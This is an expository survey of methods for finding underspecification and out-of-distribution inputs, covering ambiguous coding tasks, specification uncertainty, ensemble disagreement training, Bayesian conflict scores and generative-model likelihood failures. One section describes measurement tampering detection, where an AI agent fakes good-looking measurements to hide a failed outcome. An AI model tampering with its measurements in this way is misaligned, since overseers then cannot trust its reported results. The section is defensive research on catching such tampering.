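| Benchmark and description | All collapse | Harmless collapse | Harmful collapse | Harmful collapse with the original description |
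|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 23.8% | 32.3% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 7.4% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval, unclear | 76.2% | 65.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, unclear | 53.3% | 21.4% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

Agreement was a fairly good sign of correctness on HumanEval, where about six in seven collapsed tasks had correct programs. But about six in seven of the contradictory MBPP tasks that collapsed had wrong programs. Across the three models, harmful collapse affected 23% to 55% of the unclear MBPP tasks.

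Not all of these failures are misunderstandings. On LiveCodeBench, harmful collapse was about as common with the original descriptions as with the unclear ones, probably because the problems are hard and the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. The LiveCodeBench and HumanEval descriptions also include example inputs and outputs, which replace some of the missing information. The contradictory tasks are also harsh, because passing the tests still requires the original behaviour even though the description now supports another reading. The increase in harmful collapse on ambiguous and incomplete MBPP tasks is the best evidence that missing information causes it.

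Drawing more samples or making them more random helps only a little. On the original MBPP tasks, drawing 25 samples reduced harmful collapse for GPT-4.1-mini from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced it from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever the programs differ. A language model that had been given the intended behaviour answered in place of the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. For the other 48.7% of tasks, the programs ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The system asked only about differences between the sampled programs, so if two wrong programs differed only in how they treated an empty list, it would ask only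 about empty lists.

### Making the missing clarification a variable

An interpretation that never appears in a model's answers may still be available to the model. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026), Regneri, Scheller and Laue trained small language models on text in which one invented word replaced two related ones, such as "papango" for both "mango" and "papaya". Inside the models, these words kept their general meaning and did not resolve to either of the words they replaced. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models encoded ambiguity internally but did poorly when prompted to use that information. One way to bring out an interpretation is to include it in the prompt.

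Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, use this idea to measure how much a clarification would help. They treat what the user meant as a latent variable Z, whose values are more complete versions of the request. For "Who won the race?", each value of Z would name a particular race. A separate language model writes several candidates, and an ensemble of models answers each one. Let Y be the answer and Θ the member of the ensemble that gives it. The total uncertainty, measured by entropy H, then splits into three parts:

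H(Y) = H(Y | Z, Θ) + I(Y; Z | Θ) + I(Y; Θ).

The term H(Y | Z, Θ) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the clarification and the model are known. The term I(Y; Z | Θ), which Vashurin and colleagues call specification uncertainty, is the mutual information between clarification and answer within one model, and it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant. The last term, I(Y; Θ), is the usual measure of disagreement between models.

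Suppose that, for the list 3, "apple", 7.5, every model answers the unclarified request with 7.5 and a probability of 0.98. The entropy is 0.14 bits and the models don't disagree, so the request looks as safe as the red cube. Now suppose that "any number" and "whole numbers only" are equally likely clarifications, and that every model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.98 under each one. Averaged over the clarifications, 7.5 and 3 each have a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is 1 bit, with 0.14 bits of remaining uncertainty, 0.86 bits of specification uncertainty and no disagreement between models. The blue cube has the same 0.86 bits, with the colour and shape rules in place of the two clarifications.

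The method borrows from explicit models by listing the possible values of a latent variable Z, giving each a weight, and querying the model under each value separately. The networks remain as opaque as before. Without Z, the usual calculation combines the first two terms and counts both as noise. An ambiguous request would then look the same as the object in the dark, even if asking the user one question could resolve it.

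Vashurin and colleagues tested whether each term could identify requests with missing information. One dataset contained 1,000 passages with questions, each in an intact version and a version without the key information. Another contained 1,971 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,141 had more than one interpretation. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications of each input. One ensemble consisted of fine-tuned versions of a single small Gemma model, and another of four different models. Each score below is the chance that an underspecified input gets a higher value than a well-specified one, so guessing would score 0.5.

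| Measure | Damaged passages, Gemma | Ambiguous questions, Gemma | Damaged passages, four models | Ambiguous questions, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Total entropy without clarifications | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Specification uncertainty had the highest score in every column, while disagreement between models did about as well as guessing. The clarifications added little for damaged passages, where the entropy of the answers to the original request did almost as well. They helped much more for ambiguous questions, where that entropy was no better than guessing. This would be expected if the models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question, as the programming models did. Specification uncertainty's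 scores on the ambiguous questions, 0.60 and 0.67, are still modest, and a system that used it to decide when to ask for clarification would make many mistakes.

The method also worked on images and speech. Specification uncertainty distinguished images with 10% covered from images with 30% covered, scoring 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, and no other measure scored above 0.58. On spoken versions of the passages, it scored 0.77, against 0.74 for the entropy without clarifications. The remaining uncertainty was usually the best of the three terms for finding wrong answers to well-specified questions. A high value suggests that the system should decline to answer, because asking the user a question would not help.

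The results depend on the model that writes the clarifications. Vashurin and colleagues show that requests and answers alone are not enough to determine how much of the uncertainty comes from missing information. The same spread of answers could come from several clear intentions or from one intention with a random outcome, so any estimate needs a separate source of possible intentions. If that source supplies too few, the specification term will be too low, and if it includes implausible ones, the term may be too high.

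The M-open problem also applies to the list of clarifications. If the language model never proposes "whole numbers only", the other clarifications may all lead to 7.5. Vashurin and colleagues did not test programming tasks, so it is unknown how many of the harmful collapses their method would catch. The mixed list would be a hard case, because nothing in its description suggests that the user wanted only whole numbers.

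## Networks trained to disagree

Retraining a network often produces the same easy rule, and a language model may never write a program that follows a second interpretation. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that producing rival rules lowers a network's loss.

These methods need two sets of data. The first is labelled, such as red cubes and blue eggs with their names. The second is unlabelled and comes from the new setting, such as a pile of objects that includes blue cubes and red eggs. The network has several output layers, called heads, which each give their own answer. Every head must label the first set correctly, while disagreeing with the other heads on the second.

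*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head of the network can learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both will label these photographs perfectly. They will disagree about an unlabelled photograph of a cow in the desert, so a person can find out which head to keep by labelling that one photograph.

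### Independence or opposition

The obvious way to make two heads differ is to reward them for giving opposite answers. Lee and colleagues point out that heads trained this way can disagree completely and still use the same feature. For example, one head might use only the background, and the other might do the same but reverse its answer on every unlabelled photograph.

Their method, DivDis, rewards statistical independence instead. Two heads are independent if knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. For each pair of heads, DivDis penalises the mutual information between their answers over the unlabelled set:

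I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))].

Here, high mutual information means that one head's answers predict the other head's across many objects. In the blue cube example, mutual information related the hypothesis to the outcome for a single object, and a high value meant disagreement.

Suppose the pile contains equal numbers of red cubes, blue eggs, blue cubes and red eggs. If both heads classify by colour, the mutual information is 1 bit, and it is the same if the second head always gives the opposite label to the first. If one head classifies by colour and the other by shape, it is zero, because in this pile an object's colour gives no information about its shape. A head that answered "rube" for every object would also make the mutual information zero, so DivDis adds a second penalty that keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix.

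Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, chose opposition. Their method, D-BAT, trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. The penalty for one object is

A = −log [p₁(rube) p₂(blegg) + p₁(blegg) p₂(rube)].

The brackets contain the probability that the two networks give different labels. Suppose the first network labels the blue cube "blegg" with a probability of 0.98. If the second does the same, the penalty is about 3.2 (using natural logarithms). If the second labels it "rube" with a probability of 0.98, the penalty is about 0.04.

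The argument for training the second network to disagree with the first considers the worst case, as the cautious planning in Lavaland does. The correct rule for the new setting is unknown, but Pagliardini and colleagues assume that it also fits the labelled data. If so, the first network's error in the new setting can't exceed its disagreement there with the most different rule that fits those data. D-BAT therefore trains the second network to learn that rule. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but training was unstable.

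The unlabelled pile usually contains ordinary objects too, so D-BAT rewards the second network for classifying an unlabelled red cube as a blegg, even though every labelled red cube is a rube.

### Disagreement on a chosen fraction

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) deal with this conflict by training networks to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. They define the mix rate as the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival concepts imply different labels. A pile of 90 ordinary objects and 10 mixed ones has a mix rate of 0.1. Users of their method, ACE, have to set a lower bound on the mix rate but don't need to know its exact value.

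Suppose a batch contains one object of each kind, and the user sets the lower bound at 0.5. Two heads can disagree in two ways, and by default ACE splits the bound equally between them. It therefore needs 0.25 × 4 = 1 object for each pattern of disagreement. Early in training, the heads might differ slightly by chance, as in these made-up numbers:

| Object | Head 1, probability of "rube" | Head 2, probability of "rube" | Probability of "rube" from head 1 and "blegg" from head 2 | Probability of "blegg" from head 1 and "rube" from head 2 |
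|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blue egg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blue cube | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Red egg | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

ACE selects the object with the highest probability in each of the last two columns, here the blue cube and the red egg. It then treats the disagreement as if it were a pair of true labels. For the blue cube, it trains head 1 towards "rube" and head 2 towards "blegg". The loss for that object starts at −log 0.6 − log 0.7, about 0.87, and falls to 0.04 when both heads are 98% confident. Head 1 ends up classifying by shape and head 2 by colour. The red cube and the blue egg don't enter this part of the loss, so the heads can keep agreeing about them.

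ACE repeats the selection for every batch, which amplifies any small differences between the heads. It can also start with a bound of zero and raise it gradually during training.

If the bound is too high, ACE has the same problem as D-BAT. With a bound of 1, ACE would have to select two objects for each pattern. Even after the heads had learned the shape and colour rules, the second object would be an ordinary one, and ACE would train the heads to disagree about it.

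Daniels and colleagues worked out when each method gives the correct pair of rules the lowest possible loss. The table applies their result to a pile with as many red cubes as blue eggs, and as many blue cubes as red eggs. One head classifies by colour and the other by shape. Zero is the best value in every column.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information (bits) | D-BAT: objects penalised for agreement | ACE, bound 0.1: ordinary objects forced into disagreement | ACE, bound 0.5: ordinary objects forced into disagreement |
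|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DivDis suits a mix rate of 0.5 in this pile, and D-BAT suits a rate of 1. ACE suits any mix rate at or above its bound, but other pairs of rules can also have a loss of zero. For instance, with a bound of 0.1 and a mix rate of 1, the heads need to disagree about only a tenth of the objects.

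### Cars, digits and waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six datasets in which two features predicted every training label. In one, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a car or a truck, with zeros always next to cars and ones next to trucks. They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled pictures from 0.1 to 1.

The results mostly matched the table. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis reached its own highest accuracy at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. D-BAT's typical accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because some datasets had no feature that was much easier to learn than the other. The first network can then learn a blend of both features, which leaves the second network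 without a single-feature rule to disagree with.

They also tested the methods on Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds. Most birds appear against a matching background, but some in the training set don't, so the labels give a little evidence about which feature matters. Below, the "worst group" is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst group |
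|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The difference between 70.9% and 67.7% is small compared with the spread of about 8 points in the DivDis figure. ACE has a clearer advantage in the background column, which shows that its other head learned a recognisable second concept. But with the bound at 0.1, ACE was hardly better than ordinary training in the worst group.

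Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 81.0% or 85.6% for DivDis on the same dataset, depending on which labels they used for tuning. Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without labels from the new setting, which is more realistic and may explain their lower figure.

There is stronger evidence that training for disagreement does more than retraining. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from Waterbirds, so that bird and background matched in every training picture. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8% accuracy in the worst group, and using a few labels to select the better network raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two methods that trained further on 128 such labels.

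### Real and faked successes

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, a safety problem in which an AI agent tries to achieve some outcome and several measurements indicate whether it succeeded. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones the agent may have tampered with them to hide a failure. A detector that has learned to recognize good outcomes and one that has learned to recognize good-looking measurements will agree on every trusted example and disagree when the agent has faked success.

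The experiments used two datasets, one based on a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault and the other on generated stories. The detectors were small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Agents in these datasets never tamper when the outcome is good, so ACE needed only one pattern of disagreement, in which the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. About 10% of the untrusted examples were faked successes.

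The score was the chance that a method would rate a real success higher than a faked one. The best method scored 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that on the diamond dataset. On the stories it scored lower than the best method but still much higher than two simple baselines. DivDis scored lower than ACE on both datasets but higher than the baselines.

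The best method looks for untrusted examples in which the measurements contradict one another, a sign that the agent tampered with some but not all of them. ACE doesn't use these contradictions, so it could plausibly still work against an agent skilled enough to leave none, but Daniels and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the untrusted examples are harder in general, which could lead the heads to disagree about examples without tampering.

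### What the unlabelled data decide

In Armstrong's double-digit task, any curve of either digit is enough to classify a labelled picture. Disagreement training uses unlabelled pictures to narrow down these features. Suppose one head uses the left side of the upper digit and another uses its right side. In an unlabelled picture of a zero above a one, both sides belong to the zero, so the heads agree and training doesn't reward them for using different features. A head that uses the lower digit would disagree with both. If the upper digit instead combined the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, the first two heads would also disagree, and the left and right sides would count as rival features.

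Lee and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem by treating two functions as the same if they give the same outputs on every unlabelled input. This makes the search manageable, but it also hides any divergence that doesn't show up in the unlabelled data. If Alice's unlabelled maps contained no lava, nothing in these methods would encourage separating rewards that differ only on lava.

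The proportions in the unlabelled data matter too. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using points on a square centred at the origin. The labelled points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters. The correct rule separates left from right, but the first network learns to separate top from bottom, which fits the labelled points equally well. The two rules diverge in the upper-right and lower-left quarters.

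All hypotheses in this example are straight lines through the centre. Benoit and colleagues proved what the second one would be for D-BAT and for a version of DivDis that also trains its hypotheses one after the other:

| Unlabelled points | Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the two new quarters | 1 | Correct rule | Diagonal line, wrong on half of the unlabelled points |
| Half in the new quarters, half in the old ones | 0.5 | Exact reverse of the first rule | Correct rule |

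The independence loss produces the diagonal. A line independent of the first must disagree with it on half of the unlabelled points, but the correct rule disagrees on all of them when the mix rate is 1. The reversed rule gets every labelled point wrong, so training can select it only if the disagreement loss outweighs the loss on the labelled points. If the second rule had to fit every label, the line that disagreed most with the first would still be the correct one. The failure in this example therefore comes partly from adding the two losses together instead of requiring a perfect fit.

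The same pattern appeared in pictures of digits joined to cars and trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from the value at which the method worked best. Adjusting the weight of the disagreement loss or adding more hypotheses did not make up for this drop.

ACE partly addresses this problem, since one setting of its bound covers a range of mix rates. Users can also estimate the mix rate by training ACE with several bounds. In theory, the loss on fresh unlabelled data stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rises. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on more realistic ones. But Daniels and colleagues already knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose how large an increase counts as a rise, and they call the procedure somewhat ad hoc.

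### More heads, other networks

Networks can fit the labelled data and disagree with one another without any of them learning a useful rule. There are over a million ways to give each of 20 new objects one of two labels, and a sufficiently flexible network can produce any of them while fitting the labelled data. Benoit and colleagues proved that 39 hypotheses could fit the labelled data and differ from one another on at least half of the 20 new objects, without any of them doing better than guessing. The methods work only because networks tend to learn some rules more easily than others.

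The choice of network therefore strongly affects the results. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with different architectures and kinds of pretraining on two image datasets. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered performance by between 10 and 20 points, and no network was the best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, did not predict which networks would do well.

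The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT with the same labelled pictures and two unlabelled sets. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet (a standard image network) reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. A user without labels from the new setting would have had no obvious way to tell which network to trust.

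More hypotheses did not help in practice. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's best hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its accuracy fell with 64 heads. Lee and colleagues had found that 20 heads could cover the possible straight lines in a two-dimensional task like the one with the square, but an image network can learn far more varied rules.

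ACE does not address most of this criticism. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in every experiment and one type of network for all the realistic images. Adding heads would also complicate the selection step, because the number of ways the heads can disagree grows from 2 with two heads to 30 with five and 1,022 with ten.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) penalised networks in an ensemble for agreeing on which examples are similar. In image classification, simple classifiers built on the resulting features were clearly more accurate than those built on an ordinary ensemble's features. In language modelling, no version of the penalty did better than an ordinary ensemble on out-of-distribution text, and three methods that acted on the networks' outputs made no significant difference.

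*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) replaces data from the new setting with blurred training images. The heads must label clean images correctly and disagree on blurred ones, which avoids having to collect unlabelled data in advance. But a blurred picture of a field still shows a field, so the heads learn to disagree because an image looks unfamiliar, and have no particular reason to find a second meaning for the labels.

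### A short list without weights or names

Even when disagreement training works, it provides less information than a posterior, because it produces two heads that both fit the labelled data but no probability for either. Averaging the heads' answers weights them equally, which can hide the better head's answer.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes HyRe, a method that uses a few labels from the new setting to weight the heads. It adds up each head's errors on those labels and gives the head a weight proportional to e^(−errors). Suppose one head follows colour, another follows shape, and a person labels one blue cube "rube". The shape head's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Bayes' rule raised it to 0.98 in the original example, and HyRe would need four such labels to reach that weight. Because HyRe updates more slowly, a single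 wrong label can't eliminate a good head.

HyRe adds a different fixed, random network to each of its heads to keep their predictions different, instead of training the heads to disagree. This takes little enough compute to use a hundred heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters. However, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members of one common type of low-compute ensemble gave nearly identical predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

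Reweighting the heads can't make up for a missing hypothesis either. When HyRe adapted a reward model to preferences about harmlessness, its score rose from 50.9 to 57.7, while a model fine-tuned on such preferences reached 73.3. One likely reason is that no combination of the heads closely approximated the fine-tuned model. This is the M-open problem again, and the user has even less information than with an explicit model because nobody has written down what each head represents.

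People have to work that out from the heads' behaviour. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, recreates an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it learned to use brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier from unlabelled pictures. A person could tell from the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most that one was responding to brightness and the other to tanks. The paper reports no accuracy figures, so this is best taken as a demonstration.

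Lee and colleagues used a different technique, which highlights the parts of a picture that influence each head. When a picture showed a digit joined to a vehicle, one head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle, though both gave the same label. A person who knew that the label should depend on the vehicle could choose the right head without labels from the new setting.

Both examples use features that people can name at a glance. The maze agents that seemed to prefer colour to shape were probably responding to single colour channels, and two pictures might not have been enough to reveal that. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads that label the training data correctly can also disagree because of features unrelated to the task.

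## Low probability as a warning sign

Checking for disagreement can't detect an error shared by every hypothesis on a list or every head of a network. Another check needs only one model. If the evidence had a very low probability under that model, the model may not apply to the case. Murphy's agent uses a similar check to decide when to request new laws. This kind of check works fairly well in Bayesian networks, but it failed badly when researchers tried it on deep networks.

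### Findings that do not fit together

A low probability means little by itself. Twenty tosses of a fair coin always produce a sequence with a probability of about one in a million, and any long list of medical findings is improbable for the same reason. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, therefore compared the probability of all the findings together with the probability they would have if they were unrelated:

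conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y)].

Findings with a common cause tend to occur together, which makes the score negative. A positive score suggests a conflict.

Suppose a network covers two diseases, A and B, which each affect 10% of patients and never occur together. Symptom X appears in 95% of patients with A, symptom Y appears in 95% of patients with B, and each appears in 0.5% of all other patients. X and Y each have a probability of about 0.1, but the probability of both occurring together is about 0.001. The score for a patient with both symptoms is log₂((0.1 × 0.1)/0.001), or about 3.3, because no state of the model explains both symptoms well. If Y were a second symptom of A instead, the score would be about −3.2.

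The posterior does not show this problem. For the patient with X and Y, A and B each have a posterior probability of 49%, which looks like an ordinary choice between two diagnoses. The conflict score indicates that both diagnoses fit the findings badly, so the patient may have a disease that the network leaves out, or one of the findings may be wrong.

In Jensen's example, Mr. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off, but his seismometer shows no vibration. A burglar or an earthquake would almost certainly have shaken it. These observations score 4.5. *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (Kjærulff, 2005) gives the updated probability of a burglary as 38%, which would not seem odd.

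*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) shows that if the model is correct, a score above K has a probability of less than 2⁻ᴷ, or about 4% for K = 4.5. A score above K means that the product of the separate probabilities is more than 2ᴷ times the model's probability for that outcome. The product is itself a probability distribution, so its total over all such outcomes can't exceed one, and the model's total over them must be less than 2⁻ᴷ. Laskey calls the product a "straw model" because nobody believes it and it is used only for comparison. Small positive scores are weak evidence that the model is wrong. In one of Laskey's examples, a correct model produces them 55% of the time.

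### Tracing a conflict or explaining it away

The score also helps to locate the problem. For two groups of findings, the total conflict is the conflict within each group plus the conflict between the groups, so a program can trace a high total to its source. Jensen and colleagues tried this on part of MUNIN, a large Bayesian network for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases. The expert who built the model supplied a complete set of findings for a healthy patient, but they scored 23.3. By Laskey's bound, a correct model would produce a score that high less than once in ten million cases. Most of the conflict came from one part of the network, where the expert then noticed that a value of 200 microvolts should have been 540. Correcting it lowered the score to −1.5.

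However, agreement among other findings can hide a conflict. Kim and Valtorta (1995), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, invented a cancer network in which a lump found by touch is associated with women and diabetes with men. A patient with both findings scores about 0.5, but adding a positive X-ray, which fits well with either finding, lowers the score to −0.8. They built a different straw model that keeps the diseases but leaves out factors such as age and sex. With this model, the three findings together score about 0.5, which is positive but only a weak warning.

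A rare but coherent explanation can also raise the score. Suppose a flood, with a probability of 0.001, can set off Holmes's alarm without shaking the house. Adding floods to the network leaves the score at 4.5, because floods are so rare. But the two findings make a flood about 49 times as probable as before, and log₂ 49 is 5.6. This is more than 4.5, so counting the flood as a third finding would make the score negative, and Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the conflict as explained. Holmes then sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood to 84%.

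The program can run this comparison for every state of every variable in the network, but not for causes that nobody included. MUNIN's builders had tried adding "other" states to cover unknown causes, but it was hard to estimate how probable a finding is under an unspecified cause. They ended up adjusting those probabilities until the "other" states responded to conflicting data. The conflict score can be calculated without these estimates, but a positive score doesn't show whether the data contain an error or the network lacks a cause. Nielsen and Jensen (2006) used the measure in an alert system for industrial plants and tested it on data from a coal-fired power station.

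### House numbers that look more probable than photographs

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over whole inputs, such as images. In principle, it could screen images for a classifier by rejecting any with a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model would assign a low likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on.

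Their main model, Glow, is a flow, meaning an invertible function that maps each image to a point in a space where the distribution is a simple bell curve. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers. They trained another copy on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

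| Training images | Likelihood of the training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per number adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the images of house numbers, so outliers did not cause the gap.

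PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which describes an image through latent variables, behaved in the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting weights changed almost nothing, so this is another error that the members of an ensemble share. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs than to house numbers.

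### Why the alarm fails

One explanation is that the most probable single outcome can be unlike the outcomes that normally occur. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every actual sequence has about 100 tails. Mathematicians call these sequences the typical set. Similarly, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 standard deviations (the square root of 3,072) away, because there is far more space at that distance than near the centre.

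Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that images of house numbers are like the all-heads sequence. This fits the fact that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number, even though it gives them high likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) makes the related argument that a simple image can sit in a region that has very high density but is so thin that it contains hardly any probability.

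Low-level image statistics are a second explanation. House-number images have roughly the same average colours as the photographs, but their pixel values vary 11% to 21% less, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified version of Glow, the 2018 paper gives an approximate formula in which smaller variation around the same average raises the likelihood, whatever the network's weights. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) likewise reports that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in photographs of frogs and of house numbers.

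The estimated density could also be wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a badly chosen model. If the data form two clusters, around −1 and 1, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 0, where there are almost no data. Real images are far more complicated, so similar errors are likely. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a test based on typical sets worked well on the usual image comparisons, and concluded that the failures are not clear evidence of a wrong density.

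These explanations are compatible. Image statistics explain which images get a high likelihood, and the typical set explains why the model doesn't generate them. Estimation error probably adds to the problem, but removing that error would not solve it.

### The same cube in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed why even an exact density can mislead. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how we measure things. If f converts an old measurement x into a new one, the new density is the old one divided by the amount by which f stretches the space around x:

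p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, with all lengths equally likely. The probability density over side length is 1 for every cube. The density over volume is 33 for a cube with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.41 for one with a side of 0.9 metres. An alarm that flags densities below 0.5 would flag 18% of the cubes if the factory recorded volumes and none if it recorded sides, although either record can be calculated from the other.

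Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. Tests of typicality have the same weakness, because in coordinates that make the distribution uniform, every point has the same density and therefore counts as typical. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

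The argument also applies to explicit models with continuous variables. A Bayesian network that records side length and one that records volume can both describe the same factory perfectly and still flag different cubes as improbable. Renaming a discrete value, such as "alarm on" to "1", leaves its probability unchanged, but discrete probabilities do depend on how the modeler divides the categories. If a network splits "red" into ten equally common shades, each shade is a tenth as probable as "red" was. The conflict measure is less sensitive to this because, as long as the shade is unrelated to the other findings, the split divides both the joint probability and the product of the findings' individual probabilities by ten, leaving the score unchanged.

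Coordinates can't fully explain the failures, however. PixelCNN assigns ordinary probabilities to the 256 possible values of each pixel, and it still assigned higher probability to the house numbers.

### Comparing with a second model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar failure with DNA, which is also discrete. They trained a network on short DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor guide to its class. The share of black background pixels had a similar effect in pictures of clothing and digits.

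To correct for this, they train a second, "background" model on inputs in which they have randomly changed some of the pixels or letters, often 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns but keeps the crude statistics. The new score is the log-likelihood under the original model minus the log-likelihood under the background model, so whatever both models have learned cancels out. The table shows how often a familiar input scored higher than an unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 0.5.

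| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement on images is large, but the test on bacteria is closer to a realistic use, and using the ratio there still leads to many mistakes. Results were worst on new bacteria that were genetically close to known ones. Ren and colleagues also used other unfamiliar inputs to choose the amount of noise, and a user may not have such inputs.

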